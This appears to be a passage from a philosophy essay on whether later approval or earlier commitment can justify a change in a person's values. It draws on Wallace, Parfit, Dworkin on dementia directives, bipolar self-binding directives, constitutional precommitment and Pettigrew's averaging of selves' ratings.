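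People can also judge their existence separately from its circumstances. In *The Ethics of Existence*, Setiya (2014) describes a would-be parent who will have a child with a serious disability if she conceives now. People with this disability think their lives are good and do not regret existing, but they would rather not have faced the hardships the disability brings. We would miss this preference if we asked them only whether they were glad to be alive.

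### The painter who left his family

In the essay "Moral Luck", Bernard Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family in Paris to paint in the South Seas. He cannot know beforehand whether he will succeed. Williams argues that only success could justify the painter's choice, and that if he does succeed, he will be unable to regret it in any basic way.

In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, Wallace (2016) reads Williams as arguing that the painter's inability to regret his choice justifies it afterwards. Wallace rejects this inference because the young mother cannot wish that she had waited, yet conceiving at fourteen was still a mistake. Other philosophers think that Williams argued in the opposite direction. Wallace reports that Carla Bagnoli holds that the painter need not regret leaving because his artistic projects gave him good enough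 reasons to leave. Wallace asks in reply what could justify the decision once the painter has succeeded, other than his inability to regret it.

The painter might have been glad even if his art had failed. If he had painted badly but had children in Tahiti whom he loved, he would have been just as unable to wish that he had stayed in Paris. His success is some evidence that he was right about his talent, but his gladness is not. Neither shows that he was entitled to abandon his family.

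### Does love commit us to past disasters?

In *The View from Here* (2013), Wallace argues that being glad of what we love commits us to much more than we would like. He accepts that some gladness is conditional. A man who took an umbrella to work can be glad that he did, given that it rained, without being glad of the rain. But Wallace thinks a mother's love for her child is not conditional in this way. If she wholeheartedly affirms the child's existence, she also has to affirm the decision to conceive, because the child would not exist without it.

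Wallace compares affirmation to intention. Someone who knows that an island can be reached only by boat doesn't seriously intend to go there unless they also intend to take the boat. Affirming something, in his sense, likewise involves being willing to bring about whatever was necessary for it, if one could decide the past again. He calls this spread of affirmation back to a thing's necessary conditions the "affirmation dynamic".

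A natural reply is that the mother could wish she had had the *same* child later, for example if doctors had frozen the embryo and implanted it when she was older. Wallace agrees that this wish is coherent. But he thinks she can also ask what would actually have happened if she had not conceived at fourteen, and realistically, her child would never have existed.

Wallace sees no principled place to stop once affirmation extends from a life to its causes. If someone's distant ancestors met while fleeing a famine, on his view love for that person commits us to affirming the famine. A philosopher who loves her work may have to affirm the inequality and oppression that helped create elite universities. Wallace thinks such things cannot deserve affirmation, so our attitudes do not fully make sense. He calls this conclusion a "modest nihilism", though he does not think it gives us any reason to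 love people less.

Even if Wallace is right, this kind of affirmation is not evidence that a change was for the better. Wallace himself says that people can be committed to affirming decisions that were wrong. If love can commit us to affirming almost any calamity in history, then knowing that someone affirms an event hardly helps us tell whether it was good or bad.

There are also good reasons to resist Wallace's claim. Karen Jones and James Lenman argue that we can love people and look after them without deciding whether the conditions that produced them should have occurred. Wallace admits that this attitude is coherent, but thinks it too detached for love. He says it may suit our enjoyment of Venice, but not our relationship with a child. His objection seems doubtful, because a mother could give up everything for her child and still refuse to say whether a famine three centuries ago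 should have happened. Adams, who also thinks that love requires gladness, recommends ambivalence about the evils behind our existence. He says it would be callous to let gratitude drive out sorrow and outrage.

*Can We Intend the Past* raises the more basic objection that the idea of an intention-like attitude towards the past is confused. An intention settles what to do, and the mother has nothing left to settle about the year she conceived. In reply to a similar worry, Wallace says that she can still ask whether she would change the past if she could, and sometimes give a definite answer. But she can answer that question without forming anything like a plan, and the comparison with plans was supposed to explain why affirmation spreads to the famine.

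Some people may find it harder than others to regret the causes of what they value. In *The View from Here*, a review of Wallace's book in the London Review of Books, Thomas Nagel discusses a parent who admires the firefighter who saved her children but deeply regrets her own carelessness in starting the fire. Nagel wonders whether the firefighter could feel the same unqualified regret, since his career would have no meaning if there were never any fires.

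### Gladness without a commitment to the causes

Setiya and Camil Golub explain how people can reasonably be glad of what they love without affirming everything that led to it. Setiya's *Retrospection* (2016) defends a principle he calls "specificity", that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the facts that give us reasons than to the mere fact that such reasons exist. The young mother knows her daughter's jokes and the way she sings in the bath. She may accept that another child would have brought joys at least as great, but she doesn't know what they would have been. On this account, her preference can be rational because she knows in detail what is good in her life.

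On this explanation, her preference is also weak evidence, because she knows only one of the two lives in detail and might not keep the preference if she knew the other equally well. Knowing the details of her life also doesn't require her to be glad of a distant famine. If she read the diaries of its victims, she might have good reason to feel more strongly about their suffering.

Golub, in *Personal Value, Biographical Identity, and Retrospective Attitudes*, doubts that the amount of detail is decisive. He believes his life would have been better, by his own standards, if his parents had emigrated from Romania to France when he was a child. Yet he does not regret that they stayed, and he thinks his lack of regret would still be reasonable if he learned everything about the life he missed.

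Golub's explanation starts with attachment. In France he would never have met his wife or his present friends, and would probably not have become a philosopher, so his attachments give him reason to prefer his actual life. But attachment to valuable things cannot explain why people sometimes affirm hardships that did them no good, so he adds "biographical identity", meaning the events and experiences that have made someone who they are. For Golub, this includes doing philosophy but not the shops where he bought his shoes.

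Golub thinks that people may weigh these reasons against others, and so do not have to affirm their lives. Someone who grew up poor is not necessarily mistaken to wish that she had had an easier childhood. Something bad can even give a person *more* reason for regret when it becomes part of their identity, as with a man who thinks that a murder he committed in his youth has come to define him.

Golub (2019), in *Making Peace with Moral Imperfection*, applies this view to people who know they acted wrongly. In a hypothetical example, an actor named Greta took a job with a director she knew had been accused of sexual misconduct. She thinks this was wrong and would not do it again, but she does not wish her life had gone differently, because the job led to a relationship she values. Golub thinks her attitudes are consistent because she is attached to the relationship she has, but not to one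 that might come from doing wrong again. If the wrong had been grave enough, however, reason might have required her to regret it.

This seems more plausible than Wallace's view, because it lets people love what they have and still regret some of its causes. But it creates a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from later approval, because the more a change has shaped someone's relationships, work and life story, the more reason they have to be glad of it. A movement that has remade a recruit's whole life may therefore give him more reason to be glad than an evening class gives its students, even if the class improved their values and the movement made his worse.

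### Would they recommend it?

Some deaf adults argue that because everyone should be glad that nobody cured *them* of deafness, parents should not have deaf babies treated. Harman answers that their preference may be reasonable now that deafness has shaped their lives, without having been reasonable when they were babies. She adds that the argument is invalid whether or not deafness is worse than hearing. Someone who accepts her answer can value a deaf friend exactly as he is and still choose an implant for a deaf baby.

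The same gap between being glad of a life and approving its causes appears whenever people say they are glad of how their lives went. A woman who could not get an abortion may later be very glad of her child, but that does not show that she was wrong to want one. Harman's later advice about testimony, to ask parents for their reasons, can help here, as can asking whether people would want the same thing for someone who has not yet made the same choices or faced the same events. The young mother, now forty, might be unable to wish her own past different because she loves her daughter. She might still tell that daughter, who is fourteen, to wait before having a child, since there is no grandchild yet whose existence she would be wishing away.

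This question is less useful when a person's values have changed. A veteran who urges his nephew to enlist is recommending army life, not just expressing attachment to his own past. But if he recommends it because the army taught him to admire obedience, his advice depends on the same change of values as his gladness.

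## The view that an earlier self may bind a later one

Someone who expects and dislikes a change in his values can try to prevent his later approval from having any effect. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

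By middle age the husband has lost his ideals. He asks his wife to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise. Normally that would be enough, since the person who received a promise can waive it. But Parfit thinks she might still feel bound to the young man she married, and might deny that her cynical husband can speak for him. Parfit holds that what matters in a person's identity over time is psychological connections, such as memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. When they become weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self, much as historians divide a country's past into periods. The self who could have released the wife is then gone. Parfit claims only that his view of identity makes this conclusion more plausible.

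The example may persuade us partly because we sympathise with the peasants. Suppose instead that a young landowner despises them, fears he will grow soft, and makes his wife promise never to let him give them anything. At fifty he wants to build them a school. Few people would think she must stop him, yet his earlier and later selves may be as weakly connected as the socialist's. Parfit could reply that her promise still counts for something but the children's need outweighs it. But in the original case the peasants' need supports keeping the promise, so our reaction to that case does not show how much the promise counts by itself.

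### Ulysses and the Sirens

In Homer's story, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs for release. Parfit compares this with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he pleads for them. The friend can refuse without believing that the smoker has become someone else, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment, as extraordinary temptation clouds Odysseus's.

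After the ship passes the island, Ulysses can judge whether he was right to have himself tied up. He judges by the values he had when he gave the order, so being tied up did not cause his approval. He might also say that the knots were too tight or that hearing the song was not worth the trouble, and his crew could learn from that.

The Russian's change of values is lasting. Parfit stipulates that nothing impairs the older man's judgment, and he may have reasons for wanting the land, such as children to provide for. His wife could tell herself that he is not thinking clearly, but her only evidence would be that he disagrees with his younger self. Anyone who dislikes a friend's new religion or politics could say the same about that friend. The case for binding Ulysses therefore gives little support to binding the Russian.

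### The patient who had refused treatment

Dementia does not exactly match either case. The earlier self will not return, but the person's values changed through illness rather than experience or argument. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a real patient called Margo, who could not recognise her family or friends but seemed very happy. Dworkin imagines that, before her illness, she signed a refusal of life-saving treatment in case she became demented, and that she now has pneumonia, which doctors could easily cure. He thinks they should let her die.

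Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, and Margo still has those. Critical interests are in things that people think make their lives genuinely better, such as achievements, close relationships and living up to an ideal. Dworkin thinks that a person's critical interests depend partly on their own convictions. Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so he relies on the last view she had. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he thinks that ignoring her refusal would be crueller than following it. His argument also requires that Margo be the person who signed, since nobody may refuse treatment on a stranger's behalf. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, he therefore holds that personal identity survives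 serious dementia.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser defends the present patient's interests, which she argues depend on what the patient can still care about. Privacy, for example, may no longer matter to the well-being of someone with severe dementia. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death when patients can still enjoy their lives and take part in them. Dresser's slides, *Advance Care Planning*, add that people are poor at predicting the quality of life with dementia. Margo had never lived with dementia when she signed, so her case raises the same problem as the vampire's bite.

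In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska argues that Dworkin underestimates many patients. On her account, to value something a person need only be able to say roughly why it is good and accept that they could be mistaken, without having a theory of their whole life. Her example is Mr O'Connor, a deeply religious man who had believed that life-saving treatment should never be withheld. Alzheimer's disease wore away his beliefs, and after his wife's death he said he was ready to die. Jaworska thinks we should treat such a patient like anyone else whose values have changed. She later lowered the requirement further, to being able to care about something in a sustained way.

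Mr O'Connor's earlier self insists on treatment that his later self does not want, whereas Margo's earlier self refuses treatment that would let her go on enjoying life. Anyone who thinks Margo's refusal should bind her doctors simply because she made it when well should also give great weight to Mr O'Connor's old religious convictions.

### Did she change her mind, or did the disease change it?

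Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, objects that Dworkin and Jaworska both make patients' former values count all at once or not at all. He describes Ms Bell, who always wanted her heirlooms to stay in the family but now, with dementia, happily gives them to neighbours. On Jaworska's later view, Ms Bell's old wish counts for nothing at eighty-five, because she still cares about other things. If she cares about nothing by eighty-eight, the wish counts again. It seems odd that her interest in the heirlooms should disappear and come back because her attitude to something else changes.

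Franklin-Hall would consider each value separately. A former value still counts if the person is not *answerable* for having lost it, meaning they can no longer understand and appreciate why they held it. His example of someone who is answerable is Don, who wanted to remain a bachelor but now loves being a husband and father. Don finds his old outlook alien, but he can still see what attracted him to a life without family duties, so he has revised his view. People can revise a value in this sense just by letting it fade. Mr Amato, by contrast, used to think privacy essential to dignity, and now walks half-dressed around his care home without minding. If he cannot grasp what privacy once meant to him, he has not revised his view of it, and he still has an interest in staff covering him up.

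Mr Amato's present concerns count too, so his staff should also protect the friendships he enjoys. If his earlier and present concerns conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining him as he was just before his illness, watching his present life with sympathy. We then ask what he would want if he were about to take his present self's place. The earlier self makes the final judgment, but only after learning what the later self's life is like.

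By this test the middle-aged Russian has revised his values, since he can presumably explain what he once saw in socialism. His present values therefore determine what is good for *him*. This leaves open whether his wife still has a duty to keep her promise, because Franklin-Hall is discussing people's interests and not what others owe them.

Franklin-Hall also asks why an observer should usually side with a competent person's present values. His reason is that people make up their minds over time, and we take this seriously only if we let their later conclusions replace their earlier ones. He does not rely on the later self's greater experience, since we sometimes know that a person's judgment has got worse. His argument gives the later self authority over his own interests, but it is no evidence that his new values are better. The two believers whom somebody converted to each other's creeds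 can still understand their old creeds, so both would pass the test unless we also required that nobody had manipulated them. Franklin-Hall mentions such a requirement but leaves it aside.

### A Dutch euthanasia case

In 2016 a doctor in a Dutch nursing home ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. Before she lost the ability to decide, the woman had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in a nursing home for people with dementia. A later version said she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right. In the home she often said she wanted to die, but at other times said it was too soon. The doctor judged that she no longer understood the question, and put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. When the woman moved as if to get up, her relatives held her so that the doctor could finish.

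A court in The Hague acquitted the doctor of criminal charges in 2019, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld that result in April 2020. It ruled that a doctor may act on an earlier written request from a patient whose advanced dementia prevents her from expressing her will, and may interpret an unclear request using other evidence of what she intended. However, the patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and the doctor may not go ahead if the patient's words or behaviour show that her condition is not the one she had foreseen.

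The ruling thus gives the earlier self less power than Dworkin would. A contented patient like Margo would not qualify for euthanasia, whatever she had signed, though Dutch patients can refuse treatment in advance. This woman's case is even harder because her statement left the timing to her later self. When she said that it was too soon, she could have been exercising that power, but the courts accepted that she was no longer able to.

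### Patients who ask doctors to overrule them

People with bipolar disorder are closer to Ulysses, because their severe episodes usually end. Some write self-binding directives, also called Ulysses contracts, which ask doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, notes that patients cannot revoke such a directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

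Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Respondents were asked whether it was a good idea for doctors to respect a person's plan even if the person no longer agreed with it while ill. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 77% said yes, 10% said no, and most of the rest were undecided. The researchers then studied the reasons that 565 of them gave. Of these 565, 82% were in favour, partly because undecided people were less likely to explain their answers.

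Among those in favour, 89% said illness distorted their thinking. One wrote that when depressed or manic "I'm a different person". Those against gave more varied reasons. Half of the 65 had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date, and 40% said their thinking when ill was still valid. One enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and expected psychiatrists to disagree.

Only about 6% of the people on the mailing list responded, counting carers, and the question began with the statement that some people thought self-binding was a good idea. Still, some supporters knew from experience what they were asking for. Among those who gave reasons, 36% of supporters had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25% of opponents. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, by van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), reports a lower figure from the same survey,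 with 69% in favour of having such a clause in their own directive.

Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so the survey mainly shows what people think when well. *Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) follows one woman, "Jessica", through an episode. When well, she said professionals should follow her plan even if she contradicted it. When manic, she rejected the plan and argued that she had been depressed when she wrote it. This was partly true, because the team had postponed one drafting meeting when her mood was low. Almost a year after her detention, she again said the professionals should follow the plan. Her approval is better evidence than the clown's, because she was judging by values she had before she was detained. But the researchers chose her case for publication, and she was keen to tell her story. Her plan also had limited influence,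 since only two of at least 13 professionals she dealt with in the crisis used it to plan her treatment.

Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, but few people in the Netherlands have completed one. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had one, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. The interviewees valued the control directives gave patients and the chance of earlier treatment, and they complained mostly about practical matters, such as slow legal procedures. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compared studies from Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom and found little worry about whether the past and present selves were the same person. The Dutch interviews could not include patients who had given up their directives, and those patients might well have been more worried.

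*Effect of psychiatric advance directives facilitated by peer workers* reports a randomised trial of 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had already been hospitalised against their will. People with experience of mental illness helped some of the participants write advance directives, and this group had significantly fewer compulsory admissions afterwards. The directives were not specifically self-binding, so the result does not show what a promise to overrule the patient would add.

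### Can a society tie itself to the mast?

Many constitutions make some rules harder to change than ordinary laws. Thomas Jefferson objected in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and proposed that every constitution and law expire after that period.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes replied in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) that such rules can give later citizens more power to govern themselves. Rules that protect elections and free speech resemble the rules of grammar, which let people say things they otherwise could not. A generation that had to design its institutions from scratch would have less time to use them. Holmes's best examples are rules that keep criticism legal, because they help later citizens find and correct mistakes, including the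 founders'. His argument is much weaker for a rule that fixes the answer to a moral question.

Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), argues that citizens who want to change a constitutional right are not usually like Ulysses hearing the Sirens. They may be calm and simply disagree with the founders, who also disagreed with one another. He imagines a woman, Bridget, who settles on a religious faith after long uncertainty, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key. When her doubts return, she asks for the key back. A friend who refuses is taking sides in Bridget's argument with herself.

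Elster explored self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he came to doubt that constitutions were a good example of it. A society does not have a single mind, and the people who write constitutions are often trying to bind their opponents or later generations. The United States Constitution, for instance, prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. The delegates who agreed to this were not protecting themselves from temptation, and the people it harmed most had no say.

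### The earlier self's values have causes too

The main attraction of trusting the earlier self is that the change of values did not produce its verdict, though other changes did. The young Russian may have become a socialist because of a persuasive friend at university. Perhaps at fifteen he was devout and loyal to the tsar, and would have been horrified by what he believed at twenty-two. If being earlier were enough to give a self authority, the fifteen-year-old should have been able to bind the socialist. Franklin-Hall mentions an even younger self, a six-year-old who decides that he would like to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday.

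The earlier self's objection can also be as predictable as the later self's approval, because each judges by its own values. If people object beforehand about as often to changes that would improve their values as to changes that would worsen them, their objections are almost useless as evidence. Many people underestimate how much they will change, a tendency psychologists call the end-of-history illusion, so they may bind themselves without seriously considering that they might later disagree.

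A weaker kind of binding would impose a delay. The Russian's document could have let him keep the land if he still wanted it after thinking about it for two years. Ulysses would have stopped wanting to leave the ship within the hour, but a man with a settled change of values would still want his land after two years. Sweden uses a similar method for its constitution, which parliament can normally amend only by voting for the same change twice, with a general election in between. A delay would not help Margo, who would be no better able to reconsider her refusal after it.

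## The view that both selves must approve

If neither the earlier nor the later self deserves the final say, a natural compromise is the two-sided test, which requires the earlier self to approve of the change beforehand and the later self to approve of it afterwards. The earlier self's veto would have stopped the clown's father, assuming that the boy objected, and whoever exchanged the two believers' creeds. The later self's veto can be useful too. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a free trip to a theme park at ninety if he pays in an extra £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety, which seems a good reason to keep the £50.

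### The lawyer and the commune

Suppose a lawyer is thinking of joining a farming commune and knows that life there would change what she cares about. These invented ratings show how much she values each life now, and how much she would value it later:

| | Staying a lawyer | Joining the commune |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 6 | 4 |
| Self after staying | 7 | 3 |
| Self after joining | 2 | 9 |

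If only later approval matters, both options pass, because she would prefer whichever life she ended up leading. If both selves must approve, only staying passes. Her present self prefers it by 6 to 4, and the self who stayed would prefer it by 7 to 3. Joining fails because her present self rates it lower, and it would fail even if her later self rated it 90.

With two options, only the one the present self prefers can win both selves' approval. The later self can block that option but cannot replace it with the other. A slaveholder who dreads coming to sympathise with the people he owns could therefore veto his own improvement.

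The test usually favours the status quo, because most people like their present values, but some people want to change. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness in everything and would like to value it slightly less. He expects that spending more time with his friend Gail, who has a better balance, would move his values towards hers. He wants this change now and would presumably be glad of it later, so it passes. The changes that many of Callard's aspirants seek would pass too.

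The earlier self's approval may also provide most of the evidence that a change was an improvement. In the invented figures from the start, 95% of people whose values improved approve afterwards, as do 90% of those whose values drifted. Assume also that 60% of the first group and 30% of the second approved beforehand, and that the two approvals are independent within each group. Out of 1,000 people of each kind, 570 improvements and 270 cases of drift then pass the test of both approvals, so about 68% of the changes that pass are improvements. Requiring only approval beforehand would give 67%. The test of both approvals also rejects 430 of the 1,000 improvements.

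### When every option fails

The test gives no answer if no option satisfies both selves. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist considers someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they don't. Pettigrew's Cheragh has a similar problem with a novel she has been planning for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would think it a failure and wish she had never bothered. If she didn't write it, she would keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

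The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a related rule for plans. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) describes it as choosing the plan one will consider best at all times, if there is one. Often no such plan exists. For example, at one o'clock a man wants to spend five minutes on social media, but would rather not log on at all than spend thirty. He knows that if he logs on, by five past one he will want to stay for the full thirty minutes, so no plan is best at both times.

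However, at both times he prefers five minutes to not logging on. If approving of a plan only means preferring it to doing nothing, the five-minute plan passes the two-sided test. So anyone who uses the test has to decide what each self compares the change with, and that decision can change the result.

Both selves can also approve for reasons that conflict. In Pettigrew's example, two people, Maura and Noni, are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which may be a biography of the president or a drama about the city. Maura rates the biography 3 and the drama −5, and Noni's ratings are the reverse. Maura is 75% sure that the film is the biography, and Noni is 75% sure that it is the drama. Each therefore gives the outing an expected value of 1, compared with 0 for staying at home, and they agree to go. But whichever film it is, their average rating will be −1.

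Something similar could happen to one person over time. A woman enters a convent for the silence, finds it noisy and sociable, and comes to love the company. Her earlier and later selves both approve of her entering, but the earlier self would have objected if she had known what the convent was like. We could require the earlier self to approve of the life as it will really be, but if Paul is right about transformative experience, she may be unable to know what that life will be like.

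### Pettigrew's average

Pettigrew would average the two selves' values instead of giving each self a veto. He came to the problem while trying for years to decide whether to adopt a child. He thought becoming a parent might make him value time with the child above time with his friends, the reverse of what he valued then. He treats a person as a collective of selves, much as a university consists of different people at different times. The present self makes decisions for the collective until the next self takes over.

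An option's value is a weighted average of the ratings that the present self and the future self created by that option would give it. If the outcome is uncertain, we calculate this average for each possible outcome, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and add the results. Past selves can count too. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew suggests that we may owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put us where we are.

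Pettigrew does not average the selves' beliefs about what is likely. All of them want their beliefs to be true, so none has a complaint if the present self uses the best evidence available now. In his view, the selves have no such shared aim for their values, so a self whose values we ignored would have a complaint.

Let w be the weight given to the lawyer's present self. Staying is then worth 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w, and joining is worth 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w.

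| Weight on the present self | Staying | Joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

The calculation leaves out the 2 and the 3, her later selves' ratings of the lives they did not lead. Pettigrew therefore thinks "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning always rests on the wrong comparison. Someone who reasons this way compares the 9 the commune member would give her own life with the 2 she would give to being a lawyer. The relevant comparison is between that 9 and the 7 the lawyer would give her own life.

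He illustrates this with two set menus. The first begins with a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and ends with the sorbet. The second begins with a pill that makes the diner hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and ends with the ice cream. The diner will prefer ice cream to sorbet whichever menu he picks. If we went by later approval of the dessert, we would recommend the second menu, but the first is obviously better, because on it the diner eats something he loves rather than something he hates.

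This works well for desserts, because loving a dessert is most of what makes it good for the person eating it, but it works less well for values. A recruit's passion for a cruel movement does not make his new life better in the way that matters here, yet with fixed weights, the case for joining gets stronger as he becomes more passionate. If the lawyer would rate commune life 11 instead of 9, joining would win 6.8 to 6.4 even with a weight of 0.6 on her present self.

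Pettigrew responds by giving future selves less weight the further their values are from present ones. If the weight given to the more enthusiastic commune member fell to 0.2, joining would be worth only 5.4. This discounting helps keep people from becoming fanatics, but it equally discourages fanatics from becoming reasonable.

Bykvist, by contrast, holds that how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while leading it, and that how they would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant. The lawyer has not yet led either life, so on a simple reading she should compare the 9 with the 7 and join. Bykvist adds, in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, that a life can be better for someone even if they would not rank it higher while leading it. This theory may be right about what is good for a person, but it cannot show that the lawyer's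 values would improve, because pleasant brainwashing could also earn a 9.

### Who sets the weights?

The lawyer's choice depends on whether her present self gets more than half the weight, and Pettigrew does not think rationality settles this. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory therefore offers little practical guidance. She discusses Fernando, who can make a binding decision now to give 10% of his pension payments to charity. He wants to, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew favours making the commitment, partly because Fernando is psychologically closer to his present self and may reasonably give it more weight.

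Burri then imagines Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction. She wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same argument, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give her retired self more weight instead, because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this. But Fernanda would have to know which values were better before she could set the weights, so the average cannot help her find out whether the change would be an improvement.

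Burri still recommends the book because she doubts that any work in decision theory could give much more guidance. She is probably right, but this suggests that decision theory alone can't settle whether a change of values is good.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that people who give less weight to more distant selves can be exploited. For example, Fernando might pay £50 at forty to enter the charity scheme and, if its managers allowed it, another £50 at sixty-five to leave. He would be £100 poorer, and his pension would go where it would have gone anyway. Pettigrew replies that being exploitable does not make a person irrational. This seems right when someone's values have really changed, since a lawyer can collect fees from both sides of a quarrel without either side being irrational.

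### Comparing one self's 9 with another's 7

Averaging also requires a common scale. Decision theorists usually treat the zero point and unit of a rating scale as arbitrary. If we subtract 4 from both of the commune member's ratings, she still prefers the commune by seven points, so the new numbers describe her preferences equally well. But with equal weights, the value of joining falls from 6.5 to 4.5, well below the value of staying. As Pettigrew notes, averaging ratings from different scales is like averaging some temperatures in Celsius with others in Fahrenheit. R. A. Briggs has argued that we cannot compare different selves' ratings at all.

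As one remedy, Pettigrew considers fixing the scales using outcomes whose value has stayed the same. If the lawyer and the commune member dread toothache equally, that gives us one shared point, and a second would fix the whole scale. But the more thoroughly a person's values have changed, the fewer such points there are, and we may have to assume that toothache matters equally to both selves.

The two-sided test avoids this difficulty because it compares only ratings given by the same self, so we do not need to know whether the commune member's 9 means the same as the lawyer's 7. But the test leaves out how strongly each self feels, so a mild objection beforehand outweighs a lifetime of satisfaction afterward.

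### Howard's rule and the unbroken legs

The two-sided test can't be applied to a baby, who has no settled values, and few older children would take piano lessons if they could veto what they dislike. Howard therefore offers a different rule for parents, which compares the child's approval across all the relevant possible futures. A decision is justified if the child will reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. The rule also works for adults in small matters. Someone who will be glad to have sung at a karaoke night, and would regret not singing, has a good enough reason to sing.

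Howard does not ask which choice would make the child *more* glad, because each choice would change what the child cares about. The rule therefore doesn't help when the child would be glad either way. Stevie would be glad with or without cochlear implants, so his mother has to decide on other grounds. The lawyer would also be glad of either life, so the rule would not help her. Nor does it help with Milo, the boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth* who wants to be out of school when he is there and in school when he is not.

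In a footnote, Howard admits that the rule does not fit the clown either, since the father has no reason to expect regret whichever choice he makes. She reaches her verdict by examining how the son's gladness would arise. Whatever the father thinks of clowning, he must concede that breaking his son's legs will leave the son with fewer possible lives, because the aim is to make him a clown and nothing else. The son's gladness may therefore be an adaptive preference, so it does not justify breaking his legs. If the father leaves his son's legs alone, the son will reasonably be glad, and this gladness can justify the father's restraint.

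The father might answer that leaving the legs unbroken also closes off a life, and that a son who could never walk like a Fratellini might console himself by deciding that clowning is silly. Howard's argument therefore also depends on the claim that sound legs leave a boy with more lives worth having. That claim is plainly true here, but it is a judgment about what is valuable and does not follow from the two predictions of gladness. Howard expects approval to be only part of the justification in such cases.

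### What would a whole society have to accept?

Pettigrew notes that societies face the same problem when they try to shape humanity's far future. Williams's idea of a vindicatory history is close to a two-sided test for societies. But it requires that people with the old outlook had *reason* to accept the change, so frightening or flattering them into agreeing would not be enough.

His demand is fairer to the losing side than counting later approval, but its result depends on who speaks for the old society. When a country abolishes slavery, the slaveholders may have no reason they would recognise for giving up their power, while the people they enslaved have always had excellent reasons to want abolition. If the slaveholders speak for the whole society, abolition fails the test, though for Williams that would not make it wrong.

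A society can also change in many small steps, each of which people approve of both before and after taking it. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker studied such sequences in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005). He assumed that preferences lean towards the status quo, so people who want to move to a new situation still prefer it once they are there. He showed that, under this assumption, a sequence of steps that consumers in his model prefer when they take them never returns to its starting point. If people always preferred what they did not have, they could keep switching between the same situations forever.

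The lean towards the status quo cannot guarantee this without the model's other assumptions. Suppose that where people live affects what they prefer in this way:

| People who live | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| on farms | suburbs | farms | city |
| in the suburbs | city | suburbs | farms |
| in the city | farms | city | suburbs |

In a hypothetical case, farmers want to move to the suburbs. Once there, they want to move to the city, and from the city they want to move back to a farm. They are glad after each move, so every move passes the two-sided test, yet the third returns them to where they started. The moves cannot all have been improvements, so passing the test cannot be enough to make a change good. Von Weizsäcker's result rules out only such circles, so a sequence that never circles back could still lead somewhere terrible.

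In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a test for an unjustified preference for the way things are. When someone thinks it would be bad to increase something, such as human intelligence, we ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If they say yes, they should explain why the present level happens to be about the best one. If they cannot, we should suspect them of status quo bias.

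People may reply that any change has risks and other downsides, so Bostrom and Ord add a second step. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and we can prevent the loss with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence. When the chemical later disappears, the treatment will leave people cleverer than before. If we would use the treatment but not undo it afterwards, we apparently do not think the original level was best.

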